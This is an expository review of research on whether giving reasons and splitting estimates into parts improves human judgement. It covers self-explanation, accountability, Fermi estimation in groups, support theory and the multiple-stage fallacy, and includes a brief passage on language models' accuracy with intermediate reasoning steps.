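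Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then ran an experiment that met all the conditions recommended by supporters of the claim that distraction improves choices. The 399 participants each made one choice after deliberating and another after a word search. A sample of 175 would have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the supporters had estimated. The researchers found no evidence that distraction helped. Their meta-analysis showed that the earlier positive findings came from studies with small samples. According to Newell and Shanks, about 60% of people chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated.

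The original experiments had also made deliberation unusually difficult. People had to remember dozens of facts they had seen briefly and keep thinking for a fixed time. Thorsteinson and Withrow found that people who deliberated chose better when they had a memory aid. In 2008, John Payne and colleagues let people think about a set of gambles for as long as they liked. These people did as well as the distracted group on one task and better on another, which required weighing the chance of winning against the size of the prize.

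Whether deliberation helps seems to depend on what people already know. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed complex cases. Experienced doctors were 50% more accurate when they worked through a structured set of questions than when they answered immediately. Novices were less accurate after deliberating.

### Explaining in order to learn

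The strongest evidence that giving reasons helps comes from education. In self-explanation, students work out for themselves why something is so, such as why each line of a mathematical proof follows from the one before. In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 64 studies in which teachers or researchers prompted some students to do this. The prompted students scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher on later tests than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 71st.

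Someone who tries to explain a line of a proof may discover that she can't, and go back to find out what she missed. Some of the benefit could come from spending more time on the material. But proofs are also better suited to explanation than judgements about jam are, because everything that makes a line correct can be put into words.

Explaining is less useful when the rule has exceptions. In 2013, Joseph Williams and colleagues had people learn to sort vehicles into two categories. The best general rule used one feature and was right about 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had its own colour, so people could memorise the answers instead. Those who had to explain the categories tended to look for a general rule, and they learned more slowly and made more errors.

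Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used tasks like these to predict when language models would do worse if they produced intermediate steps before answering. They expected the steps to do harm where the problem was putting things into words or preferring simple rules, but not where people fail because of limited memory. Their results mostly fitted this prediction. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, classified strings of letters from an artificial grammar with 87.5% accuracy when it answered directly and 64.4% with intermediate steps. With the vehicles, it needed 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 with intermediate steps. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested newer models on 100 trick questions. Extended thinking raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points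 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it on some types of question. Those losses could be due to chance, since there were only five questions of each type. The questions also differed from those Liu and colleagues had used.

### Reasons for one side

When someone asks the manager why she prefers Harding, she will probably look for points in his favour. If she finds four, she may feel surer of her choice, even if she could have found four equally good points for Webb. Her reasons are all sound, but the number she found depended on where she looked, and she may treat that number as evidence about the candidates.

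In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People chose an answer and estimated the chance that it was right. They were usually overconfident, but less so if they first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason why their answer might be right made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of one when choosing the answer.

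Supporting reasons can do more harm when people still find them convincing after the evidence has been discredited. In another 1980 experiment, Craig Anderson and colleagues gave some participants invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and gave others cases suggesting that they make worse ones. Many participants still believed in the connection after being told that the cases were fictitious, especially if they had written an explanation of it. Either connection can be plausibly explained, since a firefighter has to be both brave and careful, and the explanation still seemed sensible without the cases.

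Explaining away a contradiction can make it harder to recognise. For example, "B always happens when A does" and "A happened without B" cannot both be true. In 2012, Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird asked people to explain how two statements like these could both be true. Afterwards, these people were worse at recognising that the statements were inconsistent than people who judged them before explaining.

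A general request to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies to read, one on each side. People judged the study that agreed with them to be better, and asking them to be as objective as possible did not change this. But the bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked people whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way. The manager could use the same method by asking herself whether she would mind awkwardness with clients if Harding were the awkward one instead of Webb.

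Another possible remedy is to explain how a policy works instead of why one supports it. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who tried to explain, step by step, how a policy would work realised that they understood it less well than they had thought and became less extreme. People who gave reasons for their position did not become less extreme. When Crawford (2021) repeated the experiments with larger samples, explaining the policy still made people feel that they understood it less, but it didn't moderate their views.

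In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a broader account of one-sided reasoning, arguing that people developed the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others told them. A person who wants to persuade someone needs arguments for her own side and can leave the other person to find the objections. On this view, we would expect people to be lazy and biased when they produce reasons but fairly demanding when they hear other people's.

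Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a trick similar to the one in the choice blindness experiments. People solved simple reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then judged what they were told were other people's answers and arguments, but one of these was their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

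This is good evidence that people are more critical of arguments they think somebody else made, but it doesn't show that reasoning exists to persuade. Students who explain a proof to themselves learn more, even though they have nobody to persuade. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people have found new uses for an ability they developed for arguing. That may be true, in which case the benefits of solitary reasoning don't count strongly against the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

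### Knowing in advance that someone will ask

A hiring manager may know before the interviews that she will have to justify her choice, or find out only after she has chosen. In 1983, Philip Tetlock tested whether this timing matters. Participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People usually give too much weight to what they read first, so the order of the evidence can affect their verdict. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias, but those who found out after reading did.

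A 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to examine their own views critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if they believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's view often just move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

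Accountability can also lead people to consider too much information. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to both relevant and irrelevant details. The manager might read every page of both files and let Webb's hobbies influence her because she wants to be able to say she considered everything.

These findings matter for anyone who asks people what reasoning they endorse. If a researcher asks for an answer first and a justification afterwards, the person may endorse the reasoning partly because it defends her answer. Asking what reasoning she endorses before she commits to an answer would reduce this problem, as long as she can't tell which answer the researcher prefers.

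### Moral dilemmas

Many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer by which to judge whether giving reasons helped. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Participants judged whether actions were acceptable in 48 dilemmas. Some had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on their intuitions.

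The dilemmas varied in the harms and benefits of acting, and in whether a moral norm forbade the action, as with lying, or required it, as with helping someone in need. This let the researchers separate people's sensitivity to norms from their sensitivity to consequences. Someone who cares mainly about consequences will accept a lie once it does enough good, while someone who cares mainly about norms will reject it regardless, and will also tend to approve of helping even when it does more harm than good. The researchers also measured whether people generally preferred to act or do nothing.

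Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments. It made them more sensitive to consequences in only one, and its effect on their preference for action was inconsistent. In the third experiment, a group that thought carefully about their intuitions instead did not become more sensitive to norms. The time people spent deliberating didn't consistently explain the results, so the effect seems to come specifically from looking for reasons.

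This is surprising because, according to an influential theory, reflection leads people to favour the greater good, while automatic emotions lead them to follow moral rules. Wilson's idea about what is easy to say could explain the result. A norm such as "do not lie" is short, familiar and easy to defend, while a comparison of costs and benefits is harder to put into words. But the researchers did not control which reasons people considered, so this explanation remains a guess.

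It is also unclear which answers the participants would endorse. To find out, a researcher could have the same people judge the dilemmas both ways, show them where their answers differed and ask which they would keep. They might prefer the answers they could defend, or decide that a rule they could easily state had led them to ignore something more important.

### When giving reasons helps or harms

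The effect of giving reasons depends on what the person is judging, when she gives her reasons and which side they support.

| Condition | Effect on judgement | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining material that follows a general principle | Helps people learn | Strong: 64 studies |
| Thinking of a reason why one's answer might be wrong | Helps by reducing overconfidence | Moderate: experiments on general-knowledge questions, with similar results for opinions on capital punishment |
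| Knowing before seeing the evidence that one must justify the judgement to an informed audience whose views are unknown | Usually helps, though irrelevant details may gain weight | Moderate: a review of many experiments |
| Giving reasons for liking something that is hard to describe | Can harm the choice | Limited: small studies, some with a disputed standard |
| Describing a face shortly before a line-up | Harms recognition | Strong: a large registered replication |
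| Explaining a pattern that has exceptions | Harms learning | Limited |
| Listing likes and dislikes about options described in words | No reliable change | Limited: one experiment with 153 students |
| Justifying an opinion after stating it | Changes judgement, usually by making people defend what they said | Moderate: a review of many experiments |
| Explaining oneself to an audience whose views are known | Changes judgement, often towards the audience's view | Moderate: a review of many experiments |
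| Thinking about reasons in a moral dilemma | Changes judgement towards moral norms | Moderate: three experiments by one team |

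## Splitting a quantity into parts

Quantities are useful for testing decomposition because researchers can check the estimates. If a student estimates how many steps a staircase has, someone can count them, whereas nobody can prove that she ranked five jams in the wrong order. Researchers can ask some people for the answer directly and others for the parts, and see who comes closer.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, asked people in Argentina how many steps the internal staircase of the Obelisk of Buenos Aires has. The answer is 206. Suppose a woman who has only seen the Obelisk from the street guesses 75, then tries to work it out. It looks about 70 metres tall, roughly the height of a 20-storey building, and a storey might have 10 to 15 steps. She takes the midpoint, multiplies 20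 by 12.5 and gets 250.

Her first answer was too low by a factor of 2.7, and her second was too high by a factor of 1.2. She learned nothing about the Obelisk in between, but the calculation made her use what she already knew about buildings. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, make the same point using the circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they had no idea what it would be, but would also say it was between 1,000 and 100 million.

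### How errors combine

The woman could easily have done worse the second time. Whether multiplying the parts tends to be more accurate than guessing the whole depends on how well she knows the parts compared with the whole, and on whether her errors in the parts tend to go in the same direction.

Errors in a product multiply, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Let the error of an estimate be log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value). An exact answer has an error of 0, an answer twice too high has an error of about 0.3, and an answer half as high as it should be has an error of about −0.3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, so for three components:

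error of the product = e₁ + e₂ + e₃

Suppose someone estimates a quantity by multiplying two parts. If her estimate of one part is double the true value and her estimate of the other is half, the errors cancel. If both estimates are double, her answer is four times too high, an error of about 0.6 in base-10 logarithms.

Over many estimates, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) measures how widely the errors spread:

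Var(product) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + Var(e₃) + 2[Cov(e₁,e₂) + Cov(e₁,e₃) + Cov(e₂,e₃)]

The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. It is positive if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose each of the three components has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a direct estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8. Each component has a variance of 0.09, for a total of 0.27. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the standard deviation of the product is √0.27, or about 0.52. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each covariance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045. The three covariances, doubled, add 0.27 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to √0.54, or about 0.73.

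| Method | Variance | Standard deviation | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent errors | 0.27 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| Product, correlation of 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 5.4 |
| Direct estimate | 0.64 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| Product, correlation of 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 7.9 |

Once the correlation passes about 0.69, the product is less accurate than the direct estimate, so a person can know every part far better than the whole and still lose accuracy by multiplying. Splitting the question further can also reduce accuracy. With independent errors of 0.3 each, seven components would still be slightly better than the direct estimate, but eight would be worse.

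Errors can be correlated because the same mistake affects several parts. Someone who imagines the Obelisk as grander than it is may overestimate both its height and the number of steps per storey. If her first guess of 75 still feels right, 250 will look too high, and she may reduce the number of storeys and the steps per storey until the product is close to 75. The calculation then reproduces the error of the guess, much as the manager could adjust her scores until Harding won.

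A consistent bias adds error that the variances don't capture. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With three, it would be 73% too high.

### Film, tobacco and chewing gum

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found little earlier evidence on whether decomposition helped, so they tested it on 151 business-school students. About half answered questions directly, and the others answered questions about the parts. The questions covered quantities such as the number of families in the United States, the number of high-school dropouts, packs of Polaroid colour film and pounds of tobacco.

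The hardest question was about a contest run by a Philadelphia radio station and a chewing gum company. The high school that sent in the most handwritten postcards saying "Carefree Sugarless Gum" would win a free rock concert. Students in the decomposed version estimated the population of the Philadelphia area, the percentage in high school, the percentage of high schoolers who took part and the average number of cards per participant.

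Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, the decomposed version had a larger median error in only one and was reliably more accurate in nine. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Decomposition made almost no difference to estimates of the number of families, which students already knew fairly well.

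The contest shows that a large improvement can still leave a bad answer. In one group, the median error fell from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148. The schools had sent in 66.5 million cards. If the area had 300,000 high-school students, they would have had to write more than 220 cards each on average, and few people would guess that teenagers would write so many for a contest involving chewing gum.

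Students who received the direct questions were free to break them into parts, but few wrote down any calculations. Some may have calculated silently, though it seems that many people don't spontaneously estimate quantities this way, even when it would help. The decomposed answers would therefore be a poor guide to their everyday reasoning.

It would not entirely be a record of their own reasoning, either, because the researchers had chosen the parts. In a small side test, 11 students who had to choose their own parts did worse on two problems than 11 who were given them. The difference could have been due to chance, but it may mean that some of the benefit of decomposition comes from whoever designs it.

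### When the answer is a large number

Nearly 20 years later, MacGregor and Armstrong proposed that multiplying components helps mainly when the answer is an extreme number that people are very unsure about. People have little feel for such numbers and may give an answer that merely sounds reasonable. For example, a misprint in the original article on the postcard contest gave the number of cards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

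They first reanalysed 15 problems from the 1975 experiment and from a 1988 study by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Decomposition had improved accuracy on all nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers. The typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 on the six from the 1988 study, and from a factor of 18 to 5.7 on the three from 1975. Decomposition made no overall difference on the other six problems, though the typical error rose slightly on five of them, from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

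MacGregor and Armstrong then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten new problems. The table shows the average factor by which the estimates were wrong.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct | From parts | Reliably better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Parts |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Neither |
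| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | Direct |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | Neither |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 | Parts |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | Neither |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | Neither |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | Parts |
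| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | Neither |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | Parts |

MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy for the six large numbers. However, they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other and taking the median difference. For shoes, the error factor fell from 20.0 to 15.9, which counts as an improvement of 4.1 even though the factor fell by only about a fifth. Dividing the factors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large.

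They also conclude that decomposition is risky when the answer is not extreme. Most of the evidence for this comes from the question about Argentine immigrants, since decomposition reliably helped on the coin question and the differences for presidents and bank failures could have been chance. Decomposition did badly on the immigrants question because people disagreed as much about each part as they did about the answer, so they were multiplying several quantities that were no easier to estimate than the original one. One part was the population of the United States, which people could have looked up but typically got wrong by a factor of nearly two.

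The size of the answer probably stands in for how little people know about it compared with the parts. Across the 16 problems in the 1988 study, people disagreed more about answers with more digits, which raises the error of a direct estimate. But a large number can be familiar, as the distance to the sun is to an astronomer, and asking for a distance in inches can make the answer extreme. MacGregor and Armstrong recognise the problem with units and call their cut-off of seven digits somewhat arbitrary. They had also changed it from more than seven digits to seven or more after doing the reanalysis.

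Their practical advice is more useful than the cut-off. They suggest asking a few people to estimate both the whole and the parts, and decomposing only if the estimates built from the parts agree more closely than the direct estimates. This check can still fail, because people can agree on a wrong number. MacGregor's later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, adds that forecasters should collect several estimates where possible, and can split the same problem in more than one way. This helps reveal errors caused by a particular choice of parts.

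### Whether people know how accurate they are

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely it was that their answer was within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected to be this accurate 38.9% of the time, but were 10.9% of the time. For those who split the quantity into parts, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Decomposition made people slightly less overconfident, mainly by lowering their confidence.

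For the wheat question, people gave themselves about a one-in-five chance with either method, although decomposition cut their average error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7. They seem not to have noticed how much better decomposition was. Someone deciding which method to endorse therefore can't rely on how confident each one makes her feel, and needs to see the results.

In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked participants for several figures for each quantity, to show how uncertain they were. These included a figure that participants thought the true value had only a 1% chance of exceeding, and one that they thought it had only a 1% chance of falling below. If people are well calibrated, the true value should be above the high figure about 1% of the time and below the low figure about 1% of the time. Some participants judged the quantity directly, some judged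 components that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own components.

Splitting a quantity into components had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's middle estimates or on their calibration, and it made no difference who chose the components. But it did change the direction of the errors. People who judged quantities directly tended to underestimate them, and the truth was often above their highest figure. People who used components tended to overestimate, and the truth was often below their lowest figure. Perhaps they slightly overestimated several components, and multiplying these compounded the bias.

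According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in the study by Henrion and colleagues rated the components as easier to estimate than the whole. They were even given the US population figure that had caused problems in the other experiment. The handbook chapter advises people to decompose only when they can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the whole, but these results suggest that confidence alone is a poor reason to decompose.

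In the same year, Stephen Hora and colleagues reported that decomposition did improve calibration. MacGregor and Armstrong note that it also improved accuracy on three of Hora's quantities, each with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. This fits the idea that decomposition helps most with large, unfamiliar numbers, but three quantities are too few to show why the two studies disagreed.

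### Splitting a problem in a chatroom

In these experiments, people worked alone when estimating quantities. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found that averaging the answers a few small groups had agreed on could be more accurate than averaging a large crowd's independent guesses. The researchers had no record of what the groups said, so they couldn't tell whether group members had combined their first guesses or worked out new answers.

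Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, including Navajas, recorded the discussions. They use the term Collective Fermi Estimation for when a group breaks a problem into parts, roughly estimates each one and combines the estimates. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for back-of-the-envelope calculations. ScienceAlert reports that *Nature Communications* has published the research, but the following figures come from the March 2026 preprint.

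In the first study, 500 people answered eight questions alone. They then discussed four of the questions in online groups of four, with up to five minutes for each. Nobody told them how to reach agreement. Trained raters scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on how much the group split the problem into parts, and separately on how much it combined its members' first guesses.

Groups that decomposed more made smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, so differences in decomposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in error. These groups had not started with better guesses. Groups that talked longer were no more accurate, which makes it less likely that the groups that decomposed more did better just because they talked more.

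Two conversations about the Obelisk show why the relationship might be weak. In the first, people who had guessed 75, 100, 300 and 400 bargained until they agreed on 250. In the second, people reasoned from 20 floors and 10 to 15 steps per floor, and also settled on 250.

The second study was an experiment with 240 people in 60 groups. Half the groups had to split each problem into smaller estimates, and half had to share their first guesses and combine them in any way they liked. The groups that split the problems were more accurate, by about 0.26 standard deviations. If errors in both conditions followed a bell curve, an answer from one of these groups would be better than one from a guess-sharing group only about 57% of the time, so ScienceAlert's description of their answers as consistently more accurate is too strong.

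The experiment also had no groups that worked without instructions. Decomposing beat combining first guesses, but some of the difference could be because the instruction to combine guesses made estimates worse. Sharing guesses might, for example, have discouraged people from thinking about the problem again.

In the third study, all 160 participants were told to decompose. Half worked in groups of four, and the others worked alone, typing out their reasoning in an empty chatroom. Everyone then answered the questions again individually. On the questions they had worked through, people who had been in groups improved by 0.69 standard deviations, and those who had worked alone improved by 0.28.

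Discussion therefore seems to help beyond decomposition alone. The researchers suggest that people correct each other's intermediate estimates, as when someone proposes ten steps per floor and someone else says fifteen would be better. Phrases such as "too much" and "better" were far more common in the groups, and people who used more of them made smaller errors afterwards. This fits Trouche and Mercier's finding that people are more critical of arguments they think somebody else made. But the researchers analyzed these phrases after seeing the main results, so their explanation needs a separate test.

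The study provides less evidence on whether decomposition helps people working alone. They improved, but they also spent up to five more minutes on each question. No comparison group spent the same extra time thinking in another way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from decomposition.

Decomposition helped with these questions, even though MacGregor and Armstrong's rule implies that people should have answered them directly. The questions included the number of goals at a World Cup (171), episodes of *Friends* (236) and kilograms of ice cream eaten per person per year (7). None of the answers has seven digits, since even the question about South America's population asked for it in millions. The rule may be too narrow, or it may not apply to groups, where someone can object to a bad component before anyone multiplies by it. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also discarded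 answers very far from the typical answer to a question. This is a common way to handle wild guesses, but it could hide some of the very large errors that multiplication can produce.

A study of people working alone gives weaker support. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as how long a red fox lives, and later to estimate them again. One group had to think of two similar animals first. Averaging that group's first and second estimates reduced error by about 3% to 4%, but by only about 1% or less when the researchers left out the participants with the largest and smallest improvements. Unlike in the Obelisk calculation, people compared whole animals and did not multiply parts.

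### How much evidence there is

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* is a sceptical review of decomposition in forecasting, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It focuses on estimating the chance of an event by multiplying the chances of several steps that must all happen, and it finds weak evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate. The author changed the title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was just as weak.

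Much of the review's evidence comes from a 2006 survey of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues. They found that few studies had compared decomposition with a control group, and that many proposals relied on faith that smaller tasks must be easier. Most of the exceptions they describe involved extending a series of past figures, such as monthly sales. In one, people forecast more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In another, several unusual events had affected the past figures, and people did better when they estimated the effect of each event separately. In both cases the parts are added together, so an error in one does not multiply an error in another.

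The review is right that such results provide little evidence about multiplying probabilities. It does not discuss the experiments by Armstrong, MacGregor and their colleagues, which compare decomposition with direct estimation and often show large gains. The evidence for decomposing quantities is therefore better than the review's title suggests. But these experiments cover at most a few dozen almanac questions, and the researchers usually chose the parts. Someone forecasting sales of a new product can't check the answer in an almanac and may not know which parts to choose.

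The review suggests that four forecasters could run a small test in under six hours by making 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not. The test would be worth doing, but 70 forecasts would probably reveal only a large difference and could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the chatroom experiment.

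## Splitting an uncertain event or an overall rating into parts

An estimate of the number of steps inside the Obelisk can be checked by counting them, but a 40% chance that Harding, if the manager hires him, will win a major client within a year can't be checked the same way, because it is compatible with either outcome. To find out how splitting affects judgements like this, researchers have to score people on many forecasts, or ask for the same probability in two forms and see whether the answers match.

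The manager could split this event into different ways it might happen, such as a client following Harding from his last job or a stranger answering his call. Or she could split it into steps that all have to happen, such as Harding finding a prospect, getting a meeting, making a proposal and getting a signature. If her judgement were perfect, both methods would give her the same probability. In practice, listing ways tends to raise her estimate, and listing steps can lower it.

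### Listing the ways it could happen

The usual explanation of why lists of ways raise estimates comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B, and exactly one of them must be true, then

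P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose the manager's support for "Harding wins a major client" is 4 and her support for "Harding doesn't win a major client" is 6. She judges his chance of winning one to be 4/10, or 0.40. Then she considers separately whether he might win a client he already knows or a new one, and her support for each is 3. Her total support for a win is now 6, so the chance rises to 6/12, or 0.50, although she has learned nothing new about Harding.

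The theory allows this because the support for a description is at most the summed support for its parts. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, add a step in between, in which a person sees the parts listed but judges them together:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

If the listed version had support of 5, the manager would say 5/11, or about 0.45. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make ones they already had in mind seem more important.

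In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%. Naming heart disease might hint that it is common, so Tversky and Koehler also had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit gave no hint about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

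Totals above 100% also appear when people judge several suspects in turn. A person thinking about one suspect tends to lump the others together as "somebody else" and gives them less support than they would get if judged one by one. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier study by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky in which people judged five suspects in a murder. When the researchers added evidence that incriminated all five, the total of the five probabilities went up, even though only one suspect could be guilty.

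In the model behind that study, people judging one suspect multiply the support for the other suspects by a weight that falls as the case against that suspect gets stronger. The numbers in the table are invented, and the weight is 1 minus one-eighth of the support for the suspect being judged.

| Evidence | Support for each suspect | Weight on the other four | Support for "somebody else" | Judged chance for each | Total for all five |
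|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Strong | 4 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

The suspects are equally suspicious in both rows, so each should get 0.20 both times.

Listing the ways an event could happen also raises its judged probability outside the usual laboratory trivia questions. Karmarkar (2022) cites studies of patients' survival, financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. The theory doesn't fit every result, though. When there are only two possibilities, its formula requires the two judged probabilities to add up to 1. They often do, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues report totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

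Listing more possibilities may improve an estimate if it reminds someone of a real one. But when the probabilities given to five suspects add up to 1.67, they can't all be right, so longer lists don't reliably bring people closer to the truth. Someone who wants an event to look likely can also keep adding ways it could happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example with ten separate routes to an outcome, only one of which can happen. If each has a 2% chance, the total is 20%. If a reader gives each 5%, which doesn't feel reckless, the total is 50%. The post adds that people seldom do this sum openly and more often say that there are many ways the outcome could happen.

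### What the list leaves out

The manager's list also affects how much attention she gives to what isn't on it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. Their fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches, had branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems".

Some people saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People who had seen the full tree put a combined 47% of failures under those three branches and "all other problems". Those with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", where the missing causes now belonged. They put 14% there and divided most of the rest among the branches they could see.

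Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to a branch without dividing it had only small effects. A problem's perceived importance therefore depended mainly on how many branches it had, which is up to whoever draws the tree.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, in which a judgement is a weighted mix of the evidence and an equal split.

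Suppose the weather forecast gives someone good reason to think there is a 20% chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. If she gives equal weight to this evidence and to an equal split among the possibilities, her answer depends on how the question is worded. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" suggests two possibilities, so she averages 20% with 50% and says 35%. "Which day will be hottest?" suggests seven, so she averages 20% with about 14% and says 17%. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared questions like these in 2003 and found that people's answers shifted in this way. A preregistered replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect overall but found that it depended more on context than expected.

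Partition dependence is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a vague impression more objective by breaking it into parts. Two honest analysts could draw different trees for the same car and get different probabilities from the same mechanic. Comparing the two trees would at least show them how much the choice of tree affected the probabilities.

### Listing the steps that all have to happen

If an event needs several steps, its probability is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. There is disagreement about whether people can supply the numbers, though not about the formula itself.

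Suppose Harding needs six steps to win his client, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. His chance of winning is 0.95⁶, or 0.74. The manager may feel that 95% is too confident for anything involving clients and say 85% for each step, which gives 0.85⁶, or 0.38. Underestimating each step by ten percentage points makes her underestimate the chance of a win by 36 points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, called the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his argument using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which made about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would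 pass the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

Yudkowsky thinks people make several mistakes when they multiply stages:

- They estimate the chance of a later stage as the world looks now, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already gone well.
- Even people who try to imagine this don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen.
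- They overlook other routes. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage as Silver had described it.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything look improbable. A sceptic has a motive to make the list longer.

The mistake about later stages can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that voters like Trump far more than experts realise, in which case he has a 95% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise, he has a 45% chance of passing each one. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any single stage is 50% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45). Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but his actual chance of passing all six is 8.1% (0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶), about five times higher. If he passes the first four, voters probably do like him far more than experts realised, and his chance of passing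 the last two is 68%.

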